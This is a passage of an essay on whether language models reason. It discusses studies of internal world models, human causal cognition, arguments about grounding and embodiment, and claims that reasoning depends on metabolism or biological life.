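Two results from 2026 suggest that models don't automatically learn to represent the board. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) describes a "myopic" version of the model, trained so that the calculation at each position could improve only the prediction made there, not later ones. This version represented the board much less well, but its training was also unstable and it predicted moves less accurately, so myopia may not fully explain the result. In *Chess-World-Model*, Walker and Lyons (2026) trained networks to report the exact board after a series of moves from real chess games. At 3 and 8 million parameters, Transformers did much worse than recurrent networks, which have loops. That fits the limits on what a fixed number of layers can compute, though these Transformers were very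 small.

### A taxi in Manhattan

Legal moves are weaker evidence of a world model than they may seem. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a game in which players drop discs into a grid with seven columns and 1,000 rows. A program that picks columns at random, with no record of the board, makes a legal move more than 99% of the time because columns are rarely full.

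They then trained Transformers on routes through a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 streets. Each route consisted of a start, a destination and a list of directions such as "north" or "southwest". Some models learned from shortest routes, and others from random wandering. Nearly all the next turns the models predicted were legal, and a model trained on shortest routes found the shortest path for 97% of new pairs of places.

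A better test compares how a model continues two routes that reach the same intersection and head for the same destination. The same continuations are legal for both routes, so a model with a coherent map should accept the same ones for each. A perfect map would score 1 on this test. The model trained on shortest routes scored 0.10, and the one trained on random routes scored 0.50.

When Vafa and colleagues drew the map implied by the second model's routes, it had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. To check whether a few random errors could explain this, they added errors to correct routes at the same rate, and the resulting map was much closer to Manhattan. They also tested detours by replacing some turns with the legal turn that the model ranked lowest. When they replaced 1% of turns, the share of valid routes from the shortest-route model fell from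 99% to 66%. At 10%, it fell to 6%. The model trained on random routes did far better, but completed only about half of its routes when they replaced three-quarters of the turns.

Vafa and colleagues concluded that none of the models had recovered the street map. In *World Modeling in Transformers* (September 2026), Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas reported finding an accurate map inside the model trained on random routes. For 99.6% of intersections, they could detect from the model's internal numbers at least 90% of the times the taxi was there. They also "teleported" the taxi by changing the model's record of its position to another intersection one move from the destination. For 94% of the intersections they could test, the model then usually chose the right move for the new position. A separate signal, which they call a goal compass, recorded the direction of the destination. When they removed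 it, the moves stayed legal but the taxi seldom reached distant places.

The mistakes occurred mainly because the model lost track of the taxi's location. It stores thousands of intersections as overlapping patterns in a small part of its vectors, so the signal for one intersection partly activates others. The correct signal weakens when the taxi has made at least 60 moves and is still at least 20 moves from its destination, a situation that made up 0.1% of normal driving but 5.4% of the map test. The signal for a wrong intersection can then be stronger, and the model picks a turn that would be legal there. Millière and Buckner note that a genuine representation must be able to be wrong, and in these cases the model's representation of the taxi's location clearly is wrong.

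When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct signal, the share of rides with no illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and success in the detour test rose from 63.1% to 71.9%. So the failures in the 2024 tests were partly failures of performance rather than competence. The repair was incomplete, however, since the model still failed on more than a quarter of detours. The original diagnosis still holds for the models trained on shortest routes, in which Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify fewer than a fifth of the intersections. What a model learns about its world evidently depends a great deal on which routes it sees.

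### Kepler or Newton

Streets and boards have rules but no forces. In a second study, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a Transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems. Johannes Kepler had found that planets move in ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force proportional to the two masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance:

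F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

The model predicted planets' next positions almost perfectly, accounting for more than 99.99% of the variation. The researchers then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, and used a formula-searching program to find a law that fit its answers. The search found a different law for each of five sets of solar systems, and all five were nonsensical. One made the force depend on the cosine of the cosine of a mass. When the researchers gave the program predictions from a system that had the true masses, positions and velocities, it found Newton's law every time.

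They got a similar result with Othello. After further training on new tasks that depended on the board, the models tended to treat different boards alike if the boards allowed the same next moves. The models seemed to have learned only what they needed to know about the board to predict the next move. This is compatible with Li and colleagues' finding that Othello-GPT uses an internal representation of the board in the task it was trained for, but it suggests that a model may not draw on that representation when it learns something new.

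In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure with the planets to how the 2025 model received its data. Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 tokens, and the model started training with no information that neighbouring tokens stood for neighbouring places. Liu and colleagues gave their model ordinary numbers instead, and added noise during training so that small errors wouldn't build up.

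What the model then learned depended on how much of the past it could see. With 100 earlier positions, its internal numbers encoded the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly and the force less precisely. With only two, the force was almost perfect and the ellipse less so. Two positions are enough for Newton's method because the next one is approximately

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²

where r is position and a is the acceleration that the force produces. The first two terms continue the planet's current motion, and the last bends it towards the sun.

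The version that fitted ellipses made the more accurate predictions, which supports the critics' complaint that good prediction doesn't show causal knowledge. If a comet knocked the planet off course, a model that fitted one ellipse to all 100 positions would go wrong, while one that calculated from the force could continue from the two latest positions. But Liu and colleagues didn't test this. They chose the two-step limit because they already knew Newton's law, and they gave the sun the same pull in every system, so the model never had to learn how force depends on mass. They also read the force from the model but didn't change it to see whether the predictions changed. Their experiment shows that an ordinary Transformer can represent the force, but not that it would discover the law unaided.

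### What a capable agent must contain

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that a sufficiently capable agent must have learned a world model. The term has no settled meaning (*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, 2026). Richens and colleagues use it for an approximation of the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. This is more than a record of the current state, such as Othello-GPT's representation of the board.

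The theorem assumes a world with a finite number of states and at least two actions. The agent can see the whole state, can get from any state to any other, and faces rules that never change. It can also pursue any goal made up of at most n steps in sequence, including goals that offer a choice between two such sequences. Its chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If P is the true probability of some result, anyone who can observe the agent's choices can then calculate an estimate with an error of at most

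√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

If P is 0.5 and the agent is as good as possible (δ = 0), the error is at most 0.1 when n is 51, and at most 0.01 when n is 5,001.

The proof uses the agent's choices between goals. Suppose pulling a lever sometimes turns on a light. We let the agent choose between two goals for 100 pulls: the light comes on at most k times, or it comes on more than k times. A capable agent picks the more likely one. If its choice switches when k is about 70, the light must come on about 70% of the time. We can therefore infer the probability from the agent's choices, even if nobody designed the agent to calculate it.

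Agents that care only about the immediate result of their next action are exempt. To choose the lever most likely to turn on a light now, an agent needs to know only which lever that is, not how likely it is to work. Richens and colleagues proved that such an agent can be perfect at its task while its choices reveal nothing about the probabilities.

Real agents rarely meet the theorem's assumptions. But in an artificial world with 20 states and five actions, the researchers recovered the probabilities with low average error even from agents that failed completely at some goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (February 2026) extended the theorem to worlds that the agent can't fully see, to agents that choose partly at random, and to less general agents. A language model that can work for hours on a computer still doesn't automatically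 meet the assumptions, since its success may vary widely between kinds of goals.

The theorem undermines the idea that a system could achieve long and varied goals by using surface patterns that carry no information about how the world responds to its actions. It supports much weaker conclusions about reasoning. Richens and colleagues point out that the theorem proves a model exists in the agent's choices, not that the agent uses the model to plan. An enormous table listing the best action for every goal and situation would also satisfy the theorem, just as Ned Block's lookup machine would satisfy a test of conversation. The model can also leave out some causal facts. If two things always change together, an agent may be able to predict both without learning which one causes the other. Richens and Tom Everitt had shown in 2024 that an agent needs that kind of causal knowledge to adapt to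 enough changes in how its world works.

### The same test for people

The objection also assumes that people have causal models. People do distinguish observing an event from causing it. In 2005 Michael Waldmann and York Hagmayer gave people data about several linked events and found that their predictions differed, in the right direction, depending on whether they imagined observing an event or causing it.

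Children seem to do something similar before they start school. Alison Gopnik and colleagues showed them a machine that lit up and played music when certain blocks were on top of it. Some children saw block A set it off alone, block B fail to do so alone, and the two together set it off twice. Most of them said that only A could start the machine. Other children saw B placed on the machine alone three times, setting it off twice, and they usually said that B could start it too. In both cases the machine played on two of B's three turns, so the children had taken account of whether A was there. The same correction is needed to judge the drug in the hospital example.

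Adults may also predict physical events by running something like a physics simulation in their heads. In 2013 Peter Battaglia, Jessica Hamrick and Joshua Tenenbaum asked people whether towers of blocks would fall. They compared the answers with those of a computer simulation, much like the ones in video games, that ran several times with slightly different block positions. The simulation closely matched people's answers, including their tendency to expect some precarious but stable towers to fall. The researchers called the proposed mental mechanism an intuitive physics engine. But similar answers don't establish that the mechanism is similar, in people or in machines. In 2016 Adam Lerer and colleagues trained a network on pictures of block towers. The network had no built-in simulation, yet it predicted whether towers would fall at least about as well as people did.

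Other experiments show that people's causal knowledge is patchy. In 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets. People lowered their ratings after trying to write out how the devices worked. Rebecca Lawson found in 2006 that many people couldn't say correctly where a bicycle's chain and pedals go, and some drew the chain around both wheels, which would make steering impossible.

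In 1980 Michael McCloskey and colleagues showed students a drawing of a ball rolling through a curved tube and asked what path it would take after leaving the tube. Many drew a curve, though the ball would go straight. Mary Kaiser and colleagues later found that people did much better when the question was about water coming out of a curved hose. The physics is the same in both problems, so a single general model of motion should give the same answer to both. Studdiford and Lupyan's compass problems also suggest that people don't rely on a single general model.

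If a faulty or piecemeal causal model ruled out reasoning, most of these people would not count as reasoning. A critic could claim instead that people are better than machines at finding the faults. Rozenblit and Keil's participants noticed gaps in their knowledge when they tried to explain a device. Laura Schulz and Elizabeth Bonawitz found in 2007 that even preschool children look for missing evidence. They showed children a box with two levers and two pop-up toys. If an adult had pressed both levers at once, so nobody could tell which lever raised which toy, children tended to keep playing with the box even when they had a new one to try. If they had seen each lever work separately, they preferred the new box.

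## The body and contact with the world

The preschoolers who kept playing with the two-lever box could press each lever and see which toy came up. A language model learns about levers by reading. Some critics think this difference matters more than any other and say that thinking requires a body. That can mean three things:

- Words have meaning only if something connects them to what they are about.
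- The body a creature has affects how it thinks.
- Nothing can reason without a body.

Of these claims, only the claim that reasoning requires a body would defeat the positive version outright, because a model without a body could then never reason, however much it resembled a brain. If bodies merely affect thinking, a model without one might think differently and still reason. If words need a connection to the world, a critic still has to show that models lack that connection and that reasoning depends on it.

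### The dictionary and the octopus

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked readers to imagine learning Chinese as a first language using only a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each definition would lead only to more characters, so the learner would never find out what any of them meant. Harnad called this the symbol grounding problem. He raised it as a problem for the AI programs of the time, which manipulated symbols by explicit rules.

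Harnad's solution was to connect some words directly to things through the senses and build the rest from those. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn "zebra" from the description "a horse with stripes". Few words may need this direct connection. In 2016 Harnad, Philippe Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues treated dictionaries as networks of definitions and found that about 1% of the words were enough to define all the others. But a model that learns only from text seems to lack a direct connection even for those words.

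Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied the worry to language models in 2020, with a story about an octopus. Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate desert islands and send each other telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is excellent at statistics. After listening for a long time, it can predict how B will answer almost anything A sends. It also notices that certain words appear in similar places and guesses that they are roughly interchangeable. Then it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

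The octopus handles small talk well. Next, A invents a coconut catapult, sends B instructions for building one and asks how it worked. The octopus doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, so it couldn't follow the instructions even if it had the materials. It might still pass as B by praising the idea, because B used to answer similar messages with praise. Bender and Koller say that A would then be supplying all the meaning. Finally, an angry bear chases A, who has grabbed some sticks and asks for help making a weapon. The octopus can't help, because it has never encountered a bear or a stick and has no suitable reply to adapt.

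Bender and Koller concluded that the octopus had learned the form of English but not its meaning, which they defined as the relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate. They asked GPT-2 a version of the bear question and got useless replies. GPT-2 also failed to complete "Three plus five equals", and they argued that no model trained purely on text could do this.

The prediction about arithmetic failed quickly. GPT-3, which OpenAI described the same year, was also trained purely to predict text, and it got every two-digit addition right in one of OpenAI's tests after seeing some worked examples. Present chatbots can also give sensible advice about bears. They have a great advantage over the octopus because their training text includes encyclopedias and survival guides, while the octopus heard only two people who had no need to tell each other what a coconut was. Bender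 and Koller could reply that more text is only more form, and that the better advice still means nothing to the model. Their claim about meaning would then survive, but they could no longer use the bear as evidence, since a useful answer would count no more than a useless one.

People can also reason with words whose reference they don't know. If you are told that all wugs are blickets and that Dax is a wug, you can work out that Dax is a blicket. You have to understand "all", but looking at something on the island wouldn't have taught the octopus what "all" means. Much of its meaning lies in the inferences it allows, and text contains many of those inferences. In 2022 Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued more broadly that much of what a concept means comes from its relations to other concepts. The octopus example is therefore a stronger objection to the claim that a model reasons about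 bears than to the claim that it reasons about numbers.

### Reference without a body

Coelho Mollo and Millière think that a model could have the missing connection without a body. They distinguish five kinds of grounding, the most basic of which is, in their view, referential grounding, the connection between a representation and the thing it represents. For this kind of grounding, an internal state must carry information about the thing, and evolution, learning or training must have kept the state because that information helped the system. The second condition excludes mere traces such as tree rings, which carry information about past rainfall but aren't there because the tree uses that information.

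Text can satisfy the first condition indirectly, through the people who write it. The second is harder to satisfy, because pre-training rewards a model for predicting a sentence whether or not the sentence is true. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore rely mainly on later training. When developers reward accurate answers, success depends on facts about the world. If a state that carries information about the boiling point of water helps a model answer correctly, and training preserves it for that reason, the state meets both conditions. Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest, more tentatively, that predicting text alone might be enough in tightly constrained domains such as board games.

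If they are right, a body isn't necessary for reference. They argue that it isn't sufficient either. Suppose engineers use a language model to translate spoken requests into commands for a robot, while a separate controller moves the limbs. The model's internal states have the same history as before, so they don't refer to anything new just because the robot moves. A camera wouldn't necessarily help either, because the model might learn only patterns among pixels. By contrast, developers train newer systems such as Google's Gemini Robotics on images, language, joint positions and movements together, so some internal states survive training because they help the robot act successfully.

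Wojciech Kryszak, commenting on their post, objects that the same account covers any simple automatic controller. Engineers adjust a car's cruise control until it holds the right speed, so its internal states also exist because they guide successful behaviour. Kryszak adds that a person judges the success in both cases. This is a problem for the argument from accuracy. If the people rating a model's answers share a false belief, training will reward the model for repeating it, and the model may be tracking opinion. The problem is smaller when the model writes a program and a computer runs it to see whether it works.

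Coelho Mollo and Millière can accept that a cruise control has states with content, because they say that a system can have such states without having a mind or understanding language. Their argument removes one reason for thinking that a model's words can't be about anything. It doesn't show that the model can reason, since a cruise control can represent a car's speed without being able to reason about it.

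### Learning by acting

Another argument for the body concerns how a system learns. In predictive processing, the brain changes its guesses to fit what it senses. Active inference, a theory that the neuroscientist Karl Friston did most to develop, adds that a creature can also act to find out which guess is right or to bring about what it wants. It gives each possible plan a score:

score = expected information gain + expected log P(outcome | preferences)

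The first term measures how much a plan is expected to reduce the creature's uncertainty, and the second is higher for plans that probably lead to outcomes the creature prefers. Suppose, for example, that a milk carton is equally likely to be full or empty, which is one bit of uncertainty. Looking at the outside gives the creature no information. If lifting the carton gives the right answer 90% of the time, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain afterwards, so lifting it removes about 0.53 bits. The first term therefore gives the creature a reason to lift the carton even if it has no interest in milk.

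In 2024 Giovanni Pezzulo, Friston and three colleagues used this theory to contrast animals with what they called passive AI. An animal has to predict how its own movements will change what it senses, so each movement tests its model of the world. A generative AI system learns from data that others have collected. Pezzulo and colleagues argued that this constant testing is essential for genuine understanding.

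A 1963 experiment by Richard Held and Alan Hein shows how much an animal's own actions can matter. They raised kittens in the dark, except for a few hours a day in a striped drum. One kitten of each pair walked around the drum while a system of bars carried the other along in a small gondola, so both saw nearly the same things. The kittens that walked learned to put out their paws when approaching a surface and to avoid an apparent drop, but the passengers didn't. Seeing the stripes move was not enough, because the passengers' own steps had not caused the movement.

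The passenger kittens recovered after about two days of moving freely in the light. More importantly, the experiment was about guiding paws by sight, and extending the result to reasoning would take another argument. In 2002 James Rivière and Roger Lécuyer found that young children who couldn't walk because of spinal muscular atrophy, a disease that severely weakens the muscles, did about as well as other children at searching for hidden objects. This is some evidence against extending the kitten result very far.

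Pezzulo and colleagues are right that acting can reveal things that watching can't, which also follows from Pearl's levels. But their argument supports the need for interaction more than the need for a body. A model that tests its guesses by running programs is interacting without a body. They could answer that an animal's tests matter to its survival and the model's don't, but that adds a condition about being alive. It is also possible to learn from other people's tests, as most people who understand that the Earth goes round the sun have done.

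### What the body adds to thought

The evidence that bodies affect thinking is mixed. Olaf Hauk, Ingrid Johnsrude and Friedemann Pulvermüller reported in 2004 that reading "lick", "pick" and "kick" activated parts of the brain near or overlapping those that move the tongue, fingers and feet. Some researchers concluded that understanding an action word involves partly rehearsing the action. But understanding the word could instead cause the activity, much as understanding "lemon" may make your mouth water.

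Behavioural experiments seemed to support the stronger reading. In 2002 Arthur Glenberg and Michael Kaschak found that people judged a sentence such as "Art gave you the pen" faster when they answered by moving a hand towards themselves, the direction the pen moves. In 2022 Richard Morey, Kaschak and colleagues reported that eighteen laboratories had repeated a version of this experiment. None found a reliable effect, and the combined estimate was close to zero.

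In 2016, Gilles Vannuscorps and Alfonso Caramazza more directly tested the idea that people understand an action by covertly imitating it. If they do, people who have never had arms should have trouble understanding what others do with theirs. Across eight experiments, a small group of people born with no arms or very short ones generally recognised, predicted and remembered arm movements as efficiently as people with ordinary arms. Both groups also saw a moving arm as slightly further along than it was, except where that position would have been awkward for a real arm. Researchers had previously taken this bias as a sign of covert imitation.

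So people can understand arm movements without being able to make them. This undermines a specific theory about imitation, but the body may still contribute to understanding, since the participants had spent their lives watching other people move their arms and could act with other parts of their own bodies.

People born blind offer a closer comparison with language models, because they learn about colour mainly from what others say. John Locke told of a blind man who decided, after much study, that scarlet was like the sound of a trumpet. Locke took such cases to show that words can't give people an idea they haven't got from experience. Marina Bedny's group at Johns Hopkins University has found that blind people understand colour far better than Locke's example suggests.

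In 2019 Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Bedny asked 20 people who had been blind from birth, and two groups of sighted people, to sort and compare animals by appearance. The blind and sighted participants agreed substantially about size, height, shape and skin texture, and disagreed most about colour. Sighted people found colour the easiest of these features to put into words, so the blind participants should have known it best if they had simply memorised descriptions such as "elephants are grey". Their mistakes suggested that they had instead worked out an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it was and where it lived.

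A 2021 study by Kim, Bedny and colleagues distinguished knowing what colour things are from understanding colour. Blind participants were less likely than sighted ones to give "yellow" as the colour of a banana or "red" for a stop sign. But both groups thought two bananas or two stop signs were more likely to share a colour than two cars. They gave similar explanations, saying that a stop sign's colour helps it do its job while a car's colour is mostly a matter of taste. They also reasoned the same way about invented objects. The blind participants had learned more from conversation about why things have colours than about which colours they have.

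These results count against the idea that a person must perceive something to reason about it, but they don't show that text alone would be enough. People blind from birth can touch a banana, hear a car and ask questions, so they may understand colour partly by comparing it with properties they do perceive. A model trained only on text has no perceived properties to compare it with.

In 2025, Qihui Xu and colleagues looked for effects of language models' lack of a body and senses. They took human ratings of about 4,442 words from two surveys, one of 829 people and the other of 3,500, and asked several models to rate the same words. Some ratings covered qualities such as how pleasant or exciting a thing is. Others covered how strongly people experience it through each sense, or through actions with parts of the body such as the hand or foot. The models agreed with people most on ratings unrelated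 to the senses or movement, less on sensory ratings, and least on ratings of bodily action.

Models that had also learned from images came closer to people on ratings connected with vision, which suggests that the other models' lack of visual experience was part of the problem. But the models also differed in other ways. Raja Marjieh and colleagues reported in 2024 that GPT models could reproduce much of the structure of human perception, including how colours are arranged in a wheel and musical pitches in a spiral. They found that GPT-4, which had learned from images, was not consistently better on vision in particular.

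The two studies may be measuring different things. People often write that orange is close to red, but seldom write about how much their torso is involved in reaching for a shelf. Either way, missing information about bodies would make a model worse at reasoning about some things, but not unable to reason. Someone who has never swum may misjudge how tiring it is and still plan a sound timetable for a swimming competition.

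### Whether reasoning needs a body

The blind people and the people without arms in these studies each lacked one kind of contact with the world but had the rest. Jean-Dominique Bauby, a French magazine editor, composed a memoir by blinking one eye after a stroke paralysed almost all of his body, but even he had lived in a working body for 43 years. No human being has developed without one. Evidence from people can therefore show that reasoning survives the loss of many bodily abilities, but not that it would develop with none of them.

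A critic might take this gap as evidence that machines don't reason, since everything we know to reason has a body. But everything we know to reason also descends from fish, and that doesn't show that reasoning requires fish ancestry. The critic has to say what the body does for reasoning that nothing else could do. Pezzulo and colleagues answer that it allows constant testing through action, but software can provide at least some of that.

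Language models can now also operate bodies. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts at household and industrial tasks with a simulated humanoid robot, though the models tested put only five dishes in the dishwasher in 90 attempts. Critics can no longer simply argue that language models have no way to act in physical surroundings. But each model had only five practice runs per task and kept only its notes and code from them, so a model's success doesn't show whether a body would have improved its understanding during training, or whether it needed one to reason.

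### Explaining the brain

Neuroscientists have a related dispute about whether they can explain a brain without modelling its body. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that teams at Meta, Stanford and elsewhere are training large networks on recordings of brain activity, hoping the networks will improve with more data as language models did. In November 2026, *The Journal of Neuroscience* published a debate between the neuroscientists Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault. They disagreed over whether neuroscientists can use a network that predicts recordings well to explain the brain, and whether such an explanation has to include a model of the body.

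*Artificial intelligence meets brain theory (again)*, in its review of a series of talks, describes Mineault's proposal to build "digital twins", networks that imitate a brain closely enough for researchers to experiment on the copy. A researcher could silence some of the copy's units, or show it thousands of images, without needing an animal each time.

Brunton's work emphasizes the body more. *Breaking the jar*, an essay in The Transmitter that makes the general case for this approach, describes a video of a dead trout that ripples in a current and then surges upstream towards a rock. Swirls of water coming off the rock push its flexible body forward without any input from its nervous system. Anyone who looked only at the movement might credit the brain with work that the body does. A network could learn to produce the same swimming in a quite different way from a live fish.

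Adding a body to the model doesn't remove that danger. In *The digital sphinx* (2026), Brunton, John Tuthill and two colleagues connected the wiring diagram of a worm's nervous system to a simulated fly. The worm's neurons received signals from the fly's body, and the researchers trained an artificial network to translate the activity of the worm's motor neurons into movements of the fly's legs. The fly walked very realistically, although worms have no legs. The researchers call the result biologically meaningless. The trained network could make up for the mismatch between brain and body, much as the fitted weights in a brain score can make up for differences between a model and a brain.

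If explaining the brain requires modelling the body, defenders of the positive version will find it harder to argue that a language model works as a brain does, even if the two process words alike. They would have to limit the comparison to brain functions that don't depend on the body, and show that reasoning is one of them. The evidence from blind people and people without arms gives them some support, but only for the abilities tested.

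## Metabolism and being alive

Besides moving and sensing, a living body maintains itself. A robot can have arms and cameras, but people have to build, power and repair it. Some philosophers and biologists think this difference matters more to the mind than arms and cameras do. They disagree about what machines lack because of it: consciousness, goals of their own, or the ability to reason. Only a lack of reasoning would settle the dispute about language models in the critic's favour.

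### A cell that makes itself

Metabolism is the chemistry by which a living thing takes in material and energy and uses them to build and maintain itself. A cell makes proteins and fats and assembles some of them into a membrane. The membrane controls what enters and leaves, which keeps conditions inside the cell right for making more proteins and fats. The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela called this circular organisation autopoiesis, from the Greek for self-making. A car factory isn't autopoietic, because it makes cars rather than itself.

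The philosopher Evan Thompson, who worked with Varela, argued in his 2007 book *Mind in Life* that mind begins with this kind of organisation. Sugar is food for a bacterium only because of what the bacterium's metabolism does with it. Some things are therefore good or bad from the bacterium's point of view, and Thompson regards human minds as far richer developments of the same thing.

In *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism* (2016), the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith describes how the bacterium *E. coli* finds food. As it swims, it compares the chemicals it senses now with those it sensed a few seconds ago. It keeps going straight if conditions are improving and tumbles at random if they are getting worse, which may turn it in a better direction. Godfrey-Smith calls this "proto-cognitive" because the bacterium senses and responds in ways that help keep it alive. A short computer program could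 make the same comparison, but it wouldn't starve if it got the comparison wrong.

Few people would say that a bacterium reasons, so metabolism isn't enough for reasoning. The critic needs to show that metabolism is necessary for reasoning, and Thompson's view doesn't establish that. Even if every living thing has some kind of mind, something that isn't alive might have one too. Thompson's *Could All Life Be Sentient?* (2022) considers whether all organisms can feel, and explicitly leaves artificial sentience aside.

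### Rain and arithmetic

Although Godfrey-Smith emphasizes metabolism, he accepts that a system without one can have memory and make inferences. He writes that an AI system's processing "is not fake, but it's different". He doubts whether such a system could have experience like ours.

Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, similarly separates intelligence from consciousness. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), he defines intelligence, which includes reasoning, by what a system can do, and consciousness by whether being the system feels like anything. He defends the view that only living things are conscious, though perhaps not all of them.

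Seth points out that a simulated rainstorm doesn't make anything wet, so a simulated brain might not be conscious. But a commenter on *Contra Anil Seth on AI Consciousness*, a LessWrong post, notes that a simulated calculator does add. If reasoning is more like addition than rain, a good enough simulation of it is reasoning. Seth mostly agrees that this holds for intelligence, but he suggests that some forms of intelligence might depend on biological processes that computers can't imitate well enough. If so, machines should fail at tasks that require those forms of intelligence.

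The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel distinguishes two positions in *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?* The first is that computers lack some important ability because they lack a biological feature such as metabolism. The second is that computers could have all the right abilities and still not be conscious, because they are made of the wrong stuff. If reasoning is an ability, the second position gives us no reason to doubt that machines reason.

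Several replies to Seth question the link between life and mind. Johannes Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, observes that engineers could give machines many of the features Seth associates with life, and have already started on some. A biological naturalist would then have to treat some of those machines as alive, or keep changing the requirement to something engineers hadn't built yet. *Diverse Intelligence*, another reply, questions whether we can set convincing limits on what conscious things could be made of.

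In *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction* (2025), Godfrey-Smith accepts that consciousness depends on biology but rejects Seth's explanation of why. Seth connects life to mind through predictive processing, and treats staying alive as partly a matter of reducing prediction errors. Godfrey-Smith's counterexamples include the male funnel-web spider, which can live for years in its den, catching passing prey. Staying there minimizes surprises, but the spider has to leave to mate. Corals release their eggs and sperm into the sea and get no feedback on whether the timing was right, so better timing can't make their later sensations more predictable. If Godfrey-Smith is right, the goals of living things aren't fundamentally about prediction, and a language model's skill at prediction doesn't bring it closer to having such goals.

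### Goals of one's own

Johannes Jaeger, a biologist turned philosopher, comes closest to denying that machines reason. In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (2023), he argues that an organism's first goal is to keep existing, and that nobody gave it this goal. An algorithm's goals always come from outside, even when its developers specify them very indirectly. He concludes that algorithms don't act as living things do, and so don't think as humans do.

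Yet Jaeger lists seven parts of general intelligence and says that three of them (reasoning, problem solving and some learning) can be made formal enough for an algorithm. He thinks algorithms can't manage the other four, which are common sense, setting goals, dealing with ill-defined situations, and finding new ways to represent what one knows. So by his account, a machine with no goals of its own could do at least some reasoning.

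He has since put more weight on relevance. In the Brain Inspired podcast episode *BI 241 Johannes Jaeger* (2026), he grants that current AI does plenty of intelligent things if intelligence means solving problems, but he argues that someone first has to judge which problems matter. Jaeger thinks only something that must work to stay in existence can do this, because nothing is good or bad for a thing that doesn't have to. *Naturalizing relevance realization* (Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues, 2024) concludes more broadly that algorithms have no genuine cognition because they have no problem of relevance to solve, according to the journal editorial *Varieties of agency*.

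That suggests an argument from metabolism to reasoning:

1. Language models have no metabolism and don't have to work to stay in existence.
2. Only things that have to work to stay in existence have goals of their own.
3. Without goals of its own, a system can't judge what is relevant.
4. Reasoning requires judging what is relevant.
5. So language models don't reason.

The first premise is true, and we can grant the second for the sake of argument. The fourth is also plausible. For example, to find out whether 91 is prime, you have to try dividing it by small numbers such as 7 and ignore irrelevant facts, such as that 91 was your grandmother's age.

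The argument depends mainly on its third premise. The question about 91 determines what is relevant to it, regardless of who asked it or why. A pupil who would rather be outside can still reason about a problem a teacher set. A person writing a will is reasoning about a time after her death, so her own survival can't be what makes one clause relevant and another not.

The third premise is more convincing if "relevant" means relevant to the system's own needs. But then the fourth is false, since much reasoning has nothing to do with the reasoner's needs. The argument works only if "relevant" means the same thing in both premises, but neither meaning makes both plausible.

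Jaeger could reply that questions in life are rarely as clear as the one about 91. That is true, and deciding which problems are worth solving is an important part of being a scientist. A system that couldn't do this would have a serious limitation, but it could still reason about problems people chose for it. If it also struggled whenever a request was vague, that would be better evidence for Jaeger's view, and researchers can test for it without settling what counts as alive.

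A critic could also argue that nothing without a metabolism is conscious and that only conscious things reason. Boghossian's account covers only conscious reasoning, but other philosophers allow unconscious inference. The critic can't get the second premise from Seth or Godfrey-Smith, because both separate what a system can do from what it experiences.

### Replacing the neurons

Functionalists think that a mental state depends on what it does, not on what it is made of, so they reject the argument at an earlier stage. They hold that mental states are multiply realisable, meaning that different kinds of physical system can have the same mental state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* gives pain as the usual example, since creatures with very different bodies might all feel it. If reasoning is like this, neurons are one way to produce it and silicon could be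 another.

A thought experiment from around 1980 supports this view. Suppose a surgeon replaces one of your neurons with a chip that gives the same outputs for the same inputs. The neighbouring neurons receive the same signals, so they behave as before. The surgeon then replaces a second neuron, and a third, until none are left. The philosopher and cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn wrote that you would probably keep talking as you do now. He was mocking John Searle's view of the mind, which he thought implied that you would gradually stop meaning anything by your words.

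David Chalmers later used the example to argue that your conscious experience would also survive. Ned Block objects that this begs the question, because if experience depends on biology, it would change as chips replaced the neurons. The example is stronger for reasoning than for experience. You would still notice a gap in a proof and repair it. The chips would also pass the same signals as the neurons had, so you wouldn't be looking up answers in an enormous table.

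Rosa Cao, in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* (2022), doubts that anyone could make such a chip, because a neuron does much more than receive and send spikes. Nitric oxide, for example, carries signals in the brain by drifting through cell membranes, so a replacement would have to detect it at a vast number of places. Neurons also use ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy, as a signal. Seth also cites a finding that some spikes seem to protect neurons from a build-up of harmful chemicals. In cases like these, the same process both maintains the cell and helps it communicate.

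Cao, who is also a functionalist, argues that if you describe the brain's functions in enough detail, perhaps only something very like a brain could perform them. She doesn't claim that living tissue has special powers. Godfrey-Smith likewise thinks that a person with more and more chips would start to behave differently, if only in the timing and variability of their responses. Jaeger goes further and doubts that anyone could list everything a neuron contributes, because what it contributes depends on its surroundings and history.

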